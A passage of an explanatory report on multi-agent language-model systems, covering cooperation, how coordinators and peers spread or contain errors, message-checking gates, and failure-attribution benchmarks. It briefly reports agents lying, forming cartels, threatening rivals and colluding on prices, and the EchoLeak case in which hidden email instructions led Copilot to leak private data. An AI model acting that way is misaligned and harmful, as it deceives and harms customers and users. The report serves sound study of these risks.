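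One agent, whose profile encouraged conflict, committed most of the crimes, so the experiment mainly shows that punishment failed to deter that agent. Other models might respond differently. Still, *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Hyland-Wood et al., 2026) reports a similar result from a simulated marketplace of 18 agents. A mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

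An automatic veto is narrower than the veto Apache's developers use. A program can block a theft because its designers defined theft in advance, but it can't block a mistake that nobody foresaw.

Someone also has to run the program that refuses. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organizations and had one organization host the system. When the host cheated, the system let through 71 crimes by the host's agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 false complaints against the other organizations' agents. When each organization checked the shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. This supports using a flat structure to decide what to accept when the parties don't trust each other, but the researchers designed the record-keeping protocol themselves, and the agents had no way to attack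 it.

The agents only complained about the dishonest host. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although none had succeeded, and no agent proposed expelling one that belonged to the host. By contrast, the contributors who left Node.js had recognized that complaining to Joyent wasn't working.

### Whether newer models need institutions

Anthropic argues that agents lack the institutions that make cooperation work among people. Courts, markets and peer review give people reasons to be honest and ways to correct mistakes, even though they don't make anyone a better judge of the truth. Agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Anthropic doesn't expect more intelligent or better-trained individual agents to solve the problem on their own.

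Its own experiments suggest that newer models need such institutions less. Without a court or reputation system, newer models merged more of their work and were better at spotting a liar, and Mythos 5 nearly always made a truce. If the trend continues, developers might do better to wait for the next model than to build elaborate rules for the current one.

That would be risky, because the trend depends on what agents are trying to do. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the newer models almost always acted selfishly when no arrangement discouraged it, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Those agents were told to maximize their own points, as an agent bargaining for a company might be. Anthropic's truces were also between copies of the same model. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that model families differ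 markedly in how much they cooperate, so a Mythos 5 agent can't count on an unfamiliar agent to accept a truce.

Training can also make a newer model less cooperative. Anderson recounts that Claude agents lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition after Anthropic had trained them to do business and to resist hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

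Agents that cooperate may also do so at other people's expense. When Anthropic gave competing sellers a private channel, the sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which left their customers worse off.

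## Whether a coordinator stops errors or spreads them

Suppose five agents each do one part of a job. Each has a 10% chance of making a mistake, and a single mistake spoils the whole result. All five get their parts right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, so the job fails 41% of the time. If a coordinator checks every part and catches three mistakes in four, each agent's chance of leaving a mistake in the result drops to 2.5%, and the job fails only 12% of the time. But the coordinator can also make mistakes, such as misreading the request or joining the parts badly. If its own mistakes spoil 10% of results, the job fails 21% of the time.

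More generally, let n agents each err with probability p. A checker catches a share c of their errors and spoils a share q of results. The probability of failure is then

F = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

A coordinator that hands out work without checking it has c = 0. If it spoils 10% of results, the job fails 47% of the time, which is worse than having no coordinator, unless its instructions make the workers' mistakes rarer. It would have to catch about a fifth of the workers' mistakes to make up for its own. Checking matters more in larger groups. With 20 agents, the job fails 88% of the time without a checker and 46% of the time with one that catches three in four mistakes and spoils 10% of results. That assumes the coordinator doesn't get worse as its workload grows, which is probably optimistic.

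The formula also assumes that one surviving error ruins the whole result. That fits the date library but not Cursor's browser, where Lin tolerated a small, steady error rate because other agents soon fixed the errors.

It also assumes that the agents err independently, but copies of one model often make the same mistake. If all five agents always went wrong together, the job would fail only 10% of the time. But a checker running the same model would probably share the mistake, so it would catch fewer errors. A coordinator that asks several agents the same question and picks one answer has a similar problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that such a system must fail whenever every model is wrong. Five models that each err independently on 10% of questions would all be wrong on one question in 100,000, but if they always erred together, they would all be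 wrong on one in ten. Chen shows that the average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them are wrong, so a developer has to measure that directly.

### Five architectures on the same tasks

Nobody knows the values of c and q for real coordinators, but one large experiment gives some idea of their combined effect. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with four kinds of group across 260 combinations of architecture, language model and benchmark. They published the results in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of their paper on scaling agent systems. They used six benchmarks and kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and are now more than a year old.

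The groups were independent agents, peers, a coordinator with workers, and a mixed form. The coordinators cross-checked the workers' results before combining them, while a program joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them.

The experiment's best-known result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, while groups with a coordinator amplified them only 4.4-fold. These figures, which Kim and colleagues call trace-level measures, estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each run's records. They don't count wrong answers, so they don't show that independent agents gave about four times as many. A separate task-level measure divides the share of tasks that a group failed by the share that a single agent failed.

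| Architecture | Trace-level amplification | Average success | Task-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peers | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator with workers | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Mixed | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The last column is calculated from the average success rates. Kim and colleagues' own estimate of the task-level figure is roughly 1.1 to 1.3. In both sets of figures, the differences are far smaller than the trace-level figures suggest, and groups with a coordinator did no better on average than groups of peers.

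The trace-level figures have problems too. Kim and colleagues used a single value for each architecture across all six benchmarks. It is also hard to see why independent agents should have the highest value, since they exchange no messages and the researchers recorded no coordination failures among them.

The kinds of mistake the groups made are better evidence about checking. Independent agents had a logical contradiction rate of 16.8%, compared with 11.5% for peers and 9.1% for groups with a coordinator. The gap was wider for omissions, in which an agent failed to use something the group had already established. The omission rate was 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for peers and 8.3% for groups with a coordinator. Peers and groups with a coordinator limited calculation errors that built up over several steps equally well. Mixed groups did worst on these errors. They also had the most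 coordination failures, such as misread messages, at 12.4%, compared with 3.2% for peers and 1.8% for groups with a coordinator.

A coordinator seems to stop some errors from spreading, but peers that read and challenge one another's work stop most of the same errors. The independent agents had neither a coordinator nor peers to check their work. They might have done better if the program had at least compared their answers, as in a vote.

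Fewer contradictions and omissions didn't lead to more completed tasks overall, probably because coordination used much of the token budget. A group with a coordinator took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Trials averaged only 4,800 tokens, and Cursor's and Anthropic's large projects had far more room for checking.

### Which tasks gained and which lost

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The following figures give the change in each group's success rate relative to a single agent's.

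| Benchmark | Task | Coordinator | Peers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Research for a financial analyst | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software problems | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Computer administration by typed commands | −19.2% | – | +1.7% |
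| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

The task mattered much more than the choice between a coordinator and peers. Both helped greatly with financial research, where separate agents could study a company's filings, news coverage and operations. Both did badly at PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A coordinator had one worker look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third worker's job, making the wall, was necessary. The coordinator's mistake here was dividing the task at all, which checking the workers' results could not fix.

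Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well a group would do. On configurations they had left out when fitting it, the model accounted for 37% of the variation in success, or 41% with a better measure of the language models' ability. That fit is modest, and most of it had little to do with coordination, since a simpler version using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36%.

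Trace-level error amplification had no significant effect by itself. It was associated with lower success on tasks that single agents already did well, but this result stayed significant under only one of the researchers' two statistical corrections. Kim and colleagues conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between architectures better than the spread of errors does.

The model was more useful for ranking architectures, picking the best one in 87% of held-out configurations. The most reliable finding was that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. This rule was right for 94% of the pairings of a language model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues present it as a practical rule, not a universal law. If it still holds, the stronger language models of late 2026 would gain little from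 extra agents on benchmarks like these.

### How one mistake spreads

Kim and colleagues measured the errors left at the end of a run. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead followed a single false claim from agent to agent, using a model much like those for the spread of disease.

Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. An agent that relies on it passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β. An agent drops the claim between rounds with probability δ. Then

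sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product ∏ covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. An agent relies on the claim in the next round if it already relied on it and hasn't dropped it, or if it didn't and at least one of the agents it reads passes the claim on. The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one of them passes it on.

While few agents rely on the claim, its reach is multiplied each round by about 1 − δ + βρ, so it spreads if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom, measures how closely the agents are connected. For five agents, ρ is 2 if one is a coordinator that exchanges messages with four workers, and 4 if all five are peers that read one another.

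To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to a group of five agents and watched which of them repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each structure.

| Structure | Passing rate β | Dropping rate δ | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Five peers | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
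| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |

The coordinator's group and the peers easily met the condition for growth, with βρ at 1.34 and 1.48. The one-way chain has no loops, so ρ is 0 and the condition predicts no growth, yet the codeword still reached 92% of the agents. In a short chain, a claim can reach the end without a loop to amplify it. Xie and colleagues describe their condition as a heuristic for early analysis, and it would be falsely reassuring for a chain.

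At these passing rates, a coordinator's error spreads furthest in one round. The coordinator's output goes to four workers, so an error in it reaches an average of 4 × 0.67 = 2.7 other agents. A worker's output goes only to the coordinator, so an error in it reaches an average of 0.67. A peer's output goes to four others at the lower rate, so an error in it reaches an average of 4 × 0.37 = 1.5.

The gap narrows in the second round, when the coordinator starts passing on the worker's mistake. If no agent drops the error, by then it has reached an average of 3.6 other agents if it started with the coordinator, 3.0 if it started with a peer and 2.2 if it started with a worker. So a coordinator that only relays messages delays a worker's error by about a round.

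These numbers describe how agents relay information, but they are almost no evidence of how well agents check it. The codeword had no meaning, so agents had no reason to reject it and, unsurprisingly, almost never dropped it. A claim that an agent could recognize as false might spread more slowly.

### Mistakes by workers and mistakes by coordinators

Xie and colleagues also tested a more realistic error, an outdated notice that a source of data had moved. They put it in the first agent's standing instructions in six popular frameworks for building groups of agents. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth 89% did. Some of these groups included an agent whose role was to review or test the work, so including such a role did not reliably prevent the error from spreading. But agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions, so the first agent had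 more reason to believe the notice than if another agent had sent it.

Two of the frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, have a coordinator that directs the workers and receives their results. When the notice started with the coordinator, it reached every agent in both frameworks. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. This is the clearest evidence that a coordinator can limit the spread of its workers' errors while spreading its own.

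But it doesn't prove that the coordinators recognized the worker's error. Each group had four agents, so if these rates are shares of the agents, a notice that stayed with one worker would give a rate of 25%. In many runs the worker itself probably never used the notice. A coordinator may also have left the notice out of a summary without realizing it was wrong.

How developers build a coordinator also matters. In another test, Xie and colleagues planted false claims that looked more plausible. The claims reached the final result in 42% of CrewAI's runs and 99.7% of LangGraph's, although both frameworks have the same basic structure.

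An earlier experiment found a similar difference between workers and the agents that instruct them. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, from 2024, hierarchical groups lost the least accuracy, but the researchers had put errors only into workers. In one hierarchical system, MAD, a judge decides between two debaters, and the faulty agent was a debater. In the other, AgentVerse, a critic reviews proposed solutions, and the faulty agent was a solver.

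The researchers separately tested the effect of a fault in the agent that gave out the task. In Camel, a system of two agents, the score on a programming test was 25.3 with a faulty task-giver and 29.3 with a faulty worker. In MetaGPT, a chain of agents with roles like those in a software company, the scores were 22.0 and 26.8. The test had only 164 problems, so these gaps are seven or eight problems each, but they are in the same direction as Xie and colleagues' results.

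The chains lost the most accuracy even though both ended with a tester. Unlike MAD's judge, the tester had no competing answers to compare. Checkers could also be too trusting. In all six systems, agents could accept faulty code if it contained a comment saying someone had corrected the bug.

The researchers told every agent to challenge what it received, and added an inspector that corrected messages between agents but didn't assign work. In a chain of three agents, errors had cut the programming score from 76 to between 41 and 43. With both changes, the score recovered to about 74 or 75.

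Kim and colleagues report one result that seems to contradict this. On BrowseComp-Plus, groups with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than groups with a strong coordinator and weak workers, whichever company's models they used. A weak coordinator apparently does less harm than weak workers when the workers do most of the searching. But a weak coordinator is not necessarily a misinformed one. It might still recognize a good answer when a worker finds one, whereas a coordinator that accepts a false notice will tell every worker to act on it.

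### A gate for every message

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose adding a program that checks every message before other agents can read it. The program also records each claim's lineage, meaning where the claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. It doesn't change assignment or the channels between agents.

A language model splits the message into separate claims. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of those the program has already confirmed. If a claim follows from the record, it goes through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to its author to be rewritten, along with the conflicting evidence. The program limits the number of rewrites so a disagreement can't hold up the group forever.

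Many claims will neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The operator chooses one of three settings for handling them. The fastest lets them through with a warning that they are unverified. The middle setting verifies only those from influential agents, such as a coordinator. The strictest verifies them all, using a store of facts and another language model's judgment.

Xie and colleagues planted one false claim in each run and tested the program in a chain, a group of peers and a group with a coordinator. On average, the final result was free of the claim in 89% of runs on the fastest setting, 93% on the middle one and 94% on the strictest. In the group with a coordinator, the figure fell to 58% for one kind of claim on the fastest setting. In the group of peers, it was at least 95% for every kind of claim on every setting, so the program can be effective without a coordinator.

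Asking agents to review their own messages worked much less well, keeping the false claim out of only 32% of results. Two other guards kept it out of 79% and 76% of results, but mostly by stopping the work. Only 11% and 16% of their runs produced a usable result without the claim, compared with 88% to 93% for the lineage program.

The program had to be able to stop messages to be effective. When Xie and colleagues let it detect false claims but not block them or send them back, 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, about the same as the 2.2% with no protection. So an agent that can only comment on a mistake may do little to contain it. The agent that objected to the date library's time-zone assumption would have needed the power to block the merge.

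With this kind of checking, each usable, uninfected result took about 21,000 tokens on the fastest setting and 58,000 on the strictest, compared with 13,000 when agents reviewed themselves. It also needs something reliable to check against, and Xie and colleagues built their own store of facts for the tests. Unless someone had already put the documentation into the record, the date library mistake would probably have counted as uncertain, and the fastest setting would have let it through with a warning.

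### Checkers that see only one copy

A coordinator that can reject work still can't correct an error if it has no other source of information. This helps explain why hierarchical groups did so poorly when Zhou and colleagues damaged messages between agents. The supervisor assigned the work, verified the evidence and made the decision, but the evidence could reach it by only one route. If a message disappeared or arrived with false content, the supervisor had no other source to check.

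Some damaged messages looked normal. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the agents carried on with no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The rate was 76.2% when part of a message was missing but the rest was still readable. In one run, the answer was correct, but three required pieces of evidence had disappeared from a worker's message, and the agent responsible for verification accepted the message anyway.

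The second route in Zhou and colleagues' flat workflow made the group fail much less often, but in matched comparisons about 17% of runs failed silently with or without it. A second copy helps most when a message is obviously missing, and less when the message looks complete, because the agents may not realize they need to compare it with anything.

Zhou and colleagues then added checks on the evidence and let agents fetch it again from the original source. In one test where the first delivery was damaged, a chain of agents failed all 18 runs without these protections and succeeded in all 18 with them. When the new deliveries were damaged too, all 18 runs failed again because the agents received another corrupted copy.

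This problem can also go unnoticed when the task succeeds. In one set of trials, the flat workflow completed every task, yet in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. With the extra checks, no agent did so, and the success rate stayed the same.

Switching to a different language model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. The three models were all fairly cheap, so a stronger model might detect more missing evidence. But it still couldn't recover a fact it never received unless it had another way to look it up.

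### Assigning work and checking it

The experimental results appear to conflict on whether hierarchy stops errors from spreading, partly because the errors were introduced in different places and the coordinators had different powers.

| System tested | Where the error began | What could stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD and AgentVerse | A worker | A judge or critic that saw several answers | Accuracy fell by 5.5 points |
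| LangGraph and CrewAI | A worker | The coordinator | Infection rates of 9.7% and 15.9% |
| LangGraph and CrewAI | The coordinator | Only the workers that received its instructions | Infection rate of 100% |
| Hierarchical AutoGen workflow | Messages, including those to the supervisor | A supervisor with one source of evidence | 3.2% of tasks succeeded |
| Flat AutoGen workflow | The same kinds of message | A second route for the evidence | 53.0% of tasks succeeded |

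The rows measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the systems. They do suggest that a coordinator contains a worker's error when it can check the work against something else and reject it. A coordinator that only relays work passes errors on. When the coordinator itself is wrong, its authority to assign work helps spread the error, because every worker starts from its instructions. Dochkina's Coordinator planned the work but never checked the results, so it provides little evidence about whether hierarchies contain errors.

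The agent that checks work doesn't have to be the one that assigns it. Anthropic's search for security flaws had a separate arbiter, and the lineage program worked in a group of peers with nobody in charge. Such a group has no planner whose mistakes could misdirect all the agents. A separate checker, however, may not know why the planner wanted the work done a certain way, so it may reject good work or miss a faulty request.

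A group with a coordinator also needs a way to catch the coordinator's mistakes. Telling workers to challenge their instructions may help, but workers often have too little information about the rest of the job to recognize a bad plan. A checker that reads the user's original request, instead of the coordinator's version of it, would be more likely to detect a misreading.

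## Whether a failure can be traced to the agent that caused it

When no check catches a mistake, someone has to work out afterwards where it came from. For the shop with the wrong invoices, that means finding out what each agent did, which agent's action caused the wrong dates, and what information each agent had when it acted.

Suppose the company kept a complete log of the run with a coordinator. An engineer can easily find that the time-zone agent changed how the library reads a date with no time zone at step 12, and that the coordinator accepted the change at step 20. But the log alone doesn't show whether to blame the time-zone agent, the coordinator or the engineer who wrote the tests. Choosing between them requires judging what would have happened if one of them had acted differently, which the log doesn't record.

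Which agent is to blame can depend on the information each had. If the coordinator had told the time-zone agent that users mean Universal Time, the agent was following instructions and the mistake began with the coordinator. If the agent left that assumption out of its summary, the coordinator is less to blame. If the log records what the agents wrote but not what they read, an engineer can't tell these cases apart.

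### Two definitions of the decisive step

Most research on failure attribution looks for a single decisive step, but researchers don't all mean the same thing by it. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, look for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task. Let S(i) = 1 if the run would have succeeded with step i corrected and everything after it left to unfold, and 0 if it would still have failed. The decisive step is then

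i* = min{i : S(i) = 1}

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return, the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. If C(t) is the set of all the ways the run could have continued after step t, that step is

t* = min{t : every continuation in C(t) fails}

In the date library case, different agents are to blame under these definitions. Correcting step 12 would have saved the invoices, so the time-zone agent is to blame under the correction definition. But failure wasn't inevitable until step 20, when the coordinator accepted the repair instead of rejecting it, so the coordinator is to blame under the definition based on inevitability.

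If the definition is taken literally, the point of no return would come very late in most runs, because some later agent could nearly always have noticed the mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore move the blame to a later agent only if checking was explicitly its job. Which agent gets the blame then depends on how the group is organized. In the run without a coordinator, no agent had to read objections before merging, so the blame would stay with the time-zone agent even though four others could have caught the mistake. Tracing the failure by either definition would not lead to the person who set up the board without requiring agents to read objections before merging.

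Some failures have no point of no return. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by customer-service agents and found only 66 (11.1%) in which some action had put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the goal was still reachable when the agent gave up, so labeling any one step as decisive was just a convention. The share varied widely, from none of the failures for one agent on airline tasks to 87.4% for another on telecom tasks. These agents worked alone, but groups can also fail by omission. If no agent reads an objection, for example, the log has no step that records the omission.

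### When two agents cause a failure together

Suppose the old library printed a warning whenever a date had no time zone, and the agent working on speed removed the warning to save time. The invoices were wrong only because of both this change and the time-zone agent's repair. With the warning, the shop would have noticed the problem and added its time zone. Without the repair, the dates would have been right anyway. Under the correction definition, the decisive step is whichever change came first, so reversing their order would shift the blame to the other agent even though the harm would be the same.

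Now suppose two agents, working on separate parts of the library, each assumed Universal Time, and either assumption was enough to produce the wrong date. Correcting only one would have left the invoices wrong, so no step counts as decisive under the correction definition, even though both agents made the mistake. An engineer using a tool that always blames one agent might fix that agent's code, release the library again and get the same complaint from the shop.

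Failures with several errors seem common. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81.1% of the 143 annotated agent logs in TRAIL contain more than one error, with an average of about four. *ASCon* (2026) therefore defines the answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure.

Finding every faulty agent is harder than finding one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that on Aegis, a benchmark for identifying the faulty agents in a conversation, GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of conversations. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit, understates the difficulty. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on it, but blaming every agent scored 49.2%.

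Experts also disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. For the MP-Bench benchmark, three specialists independently marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and that 56.1% were marked by only one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. One specialist might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code.

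People can agree more closely than this. Chen and colleagues asked experts with complete logs and a shared definition to name one responsible agent and one decisive step. The experts' independent answers agreed fairly well, at 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But a shared definition only makes people answer the same question. If a failure has two causes, they could all name the same one and leave out the other.

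### How well models find the culprit

Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025, was the starting point for most of this research. It contains logs of failures from 127 systems, in which people marked the agent and step at fault. The paper that introduced it tested three ways for a language model to find them: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time and stopping at the decisive mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

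A model could have matched the figure for steps without reading the logs. Naagarajan and Streif found that always blaming the last step was right 12% of the time on Who&When's hand-built systems, and always blaming the first step was right 16% on its automatically generated ones.

The problem was partly that the logs left out what the agents had read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this made at least 21% of the benchmark's 184 failures impossible to attribute reliably. They built a new benchmark of 220 failures with complete logs, had an agent investigate each failure, and then withheld parts of the record to see how much those parts mattered.

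| What the investigating agent could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| What each agent produced | 54% | 17% |
| The same, plus a description of the system and its agents | 56% | 19% |
| What each agent produced and received | 57% | 23% |
| All of these | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, plus the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Either kind of extra information helped only a little by itself, but the two together helped a lot. This makes sense, because what an agent read is most revealing to someone who also knows its job. The investigator also had the correct answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy with complete logs fell to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

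Newer methods have also done better on Who&When. Naagarajan and Streif give the best published step accuracy as 28% on the hand-built systems and 52% on the automatically generated ones, both well above what always blaming a fixed position would achieve. Liao and colleagues report gains of 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points over the best earlier results in their comparison. Their method starts from the wrong answer and traces backward through the steps that supplied information to it. It then works forward to see where errors entered, spread or were corrected, and separately looks for agents stuck repeating themselves. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

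High scores should be read with some caution, because a model can learn quirks of the benchmark instead of how to investigate. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* includes only errors that turned success into failure. This makes the labels reliable, but each failure has only one planted cause, so scores on the benchmark are weak evidence that a model can trace failures with joint causes.

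In the logs from one agent that plays text games, the agent's reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these logs found nearly every error, while GPT-4.1, without this training, found 58.8%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, compared with at most 9 for untrained models.

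Training can still help. *AgenTracer* reports that its small model, trained partly on planted errors, beat much larger general models by up to 18.18% on Who&When. The failures in Who&When were not planted, so this result is harder to explain by a quirk of planted errors.

In and colleagues are more optimistic about untrained models. They asked each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared the ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-built systems, compared with 0.13 for random rankings, and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, compared with 0.31. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated models by accepting only one answer. But beating random rankings is weak evidence that a model can trace failures, because always blaming the step in a fixed position can beat them too.

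At these levels of accuracy, an engineer can use a model's answer to decide where to look, but not which agent to blame. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model's suggestion separate from the official finding, which a person signs. It also advises ruling out a faulty test or environment before blaming any agent. In the date library, a gap in the tests let the mistake through, and replacing the time-zone agent wouldn't close that gap.

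### Testing a cause by running the system again

Most of these methods only estimate what would have happened. The judge in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, reads the log and decides which correction would probably have changed the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should test that by rerunning the agent without it.

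To test whether the time-zone agent went wrong because it hadn't seen the manual, an engineer would restore the code and the agents' histories as they were just before step 12. The engineer would then continue the run from that point many times with the manual's sentence about local time added to that agent's history, and many times without it. The repetitions are needed because models can respond differently to the same input. If the dates come out right much more often with the sentence, its absence was a cause. The engineer can test joint causes in the same way, by correcting each suspected mistake alone and then both together.

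The engineer has to restore the code as well as the history. Deleting only the time-zone agent's finding from the shared board would show how the leap-year agent behaves without it, but the faulty repair would still be in the code, so the engineer wouldn't learn what would have happened without the mistake.

Restoring everything that affects a run is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each one using a fixed set of rules instead of a language model. The restored copies matched the saved states exactly, but their continuations diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that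 too, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

To find this problem, an engineer has to compare a restored copy with the original run, step by step. The obvious checks would have missed it, because the restored copies all agreed with one another and the final score was the same every time. A group of agents running at the same time would presumably be even harder to restore, since the order in which their messages arrived could also matter.

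Rerunning the system added only about three points to step accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but the investigator mostly used reruns to check single steps it already suspected. *Verifying the Verifiers* had more success with the simpler job of sorting failures on a software benchmark by cause. Its best system, which could run code and tests, agreed with people almost as closely as they agreed with one another (0.833 against 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement). Weaker models too often classified the agent's mistakes as defects in the task.

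### Whether a coordinator makes failures easier to trace

The main benchmarks include no leaderless groups, so they can't show whether a failure in such a group can be traced to the agent that caused it. Who&When and MP-Bench draw on Magentic-One, in which a coordinator directs a fixed set of specialists, and Captain-Agent, in which a controller assembles a new team for each task. Chen and colleagues use both systems and add SWE-Agent, a single agent. Their investigator performed similarly on all three, finding the right agent in 67.0% of Magentic-One's failures and 67.1% of Captain-Agent's, and the right component in 63.6% of SWE-Agent's.

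Their results suggest that a coordinator's own mistakes can be hard to trace. In Magentic-One, failures tended to begin early, when the coordinator was planning and assigning the work. Accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of a run, compared with 52% when it fell in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until a worker fails to carry it out, and by then the worker appears to be at fault.

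A coordinator should help in other ways, though. Its history lists the assignments and the returned results in order, so an investigator can use it as an index to the whole run. But those results are often summaries, and the mistake may be in what a worker left out. The five developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed wanted to move from an overview of a run to the original messages and tool results behind it. One also wanted a systematic record of which tasks each agent received and in what order the agents worked.

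Peers may leave more evidence, but it is scattered across their messages to one another, and no single history shows which message led an agent to act. Liao and colleagues use a language model to reconstruct these connections from the log, so the model can miss some or invent others. Xie and colleagues' program records where each claim came from as agents pass it on, so investigators would have to guess less.

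With a shared code base, an investigator can see every change and the account that made it, but often not the reason. The agent whose work fails may also have inherited someone else's mistake. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's ChainSWE experiment, agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same program. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each started from correct code and 36.5% when they had to build on earlier fixes. The condition of the inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures, so blaming the agent that made the last change would often have been wrong.

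A coordinator may make it easier to find out which agent received which job, and a shared code base makes it easier to find out which agent changed what. Both kinds of system still need to record what each agent read.

### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that companies should keep in case something goes wrong. Most of these records would help with the date library.

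| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Instructions, messages and files each agent received | Whether the time-zone agent had seen the manual |
| Tool calls, results and errors | Which tests ran and what they checked |
| Versions and settings of models, prompts and tools | How to rerun the system as it was |
| Each agent's access to tools and accounts | Whether the agent that objected could have blocked the merge |
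| Times and identifiers | Which agent acted, and in what order |

The log should also show where each message appeared to come from when the agent read it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the same wording appeared in their own reasoning.

Several agents may share one name, and the model or role behind a name may change, so a name is not enough to identify an agent. A more useful identifier would stay with one running copy of an agent and link it to its model version, instructions and permissions. If the agent's owner changed any of these during a job, the log would need to record when.

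Agents' written reasoning may reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. They still want companies to keep it for investigators, whereas Zhu's proposed log leaves it out.

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the need for fuller records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public reports don't show whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognized them as malicious and still followed them. These two problems might need different fixes.

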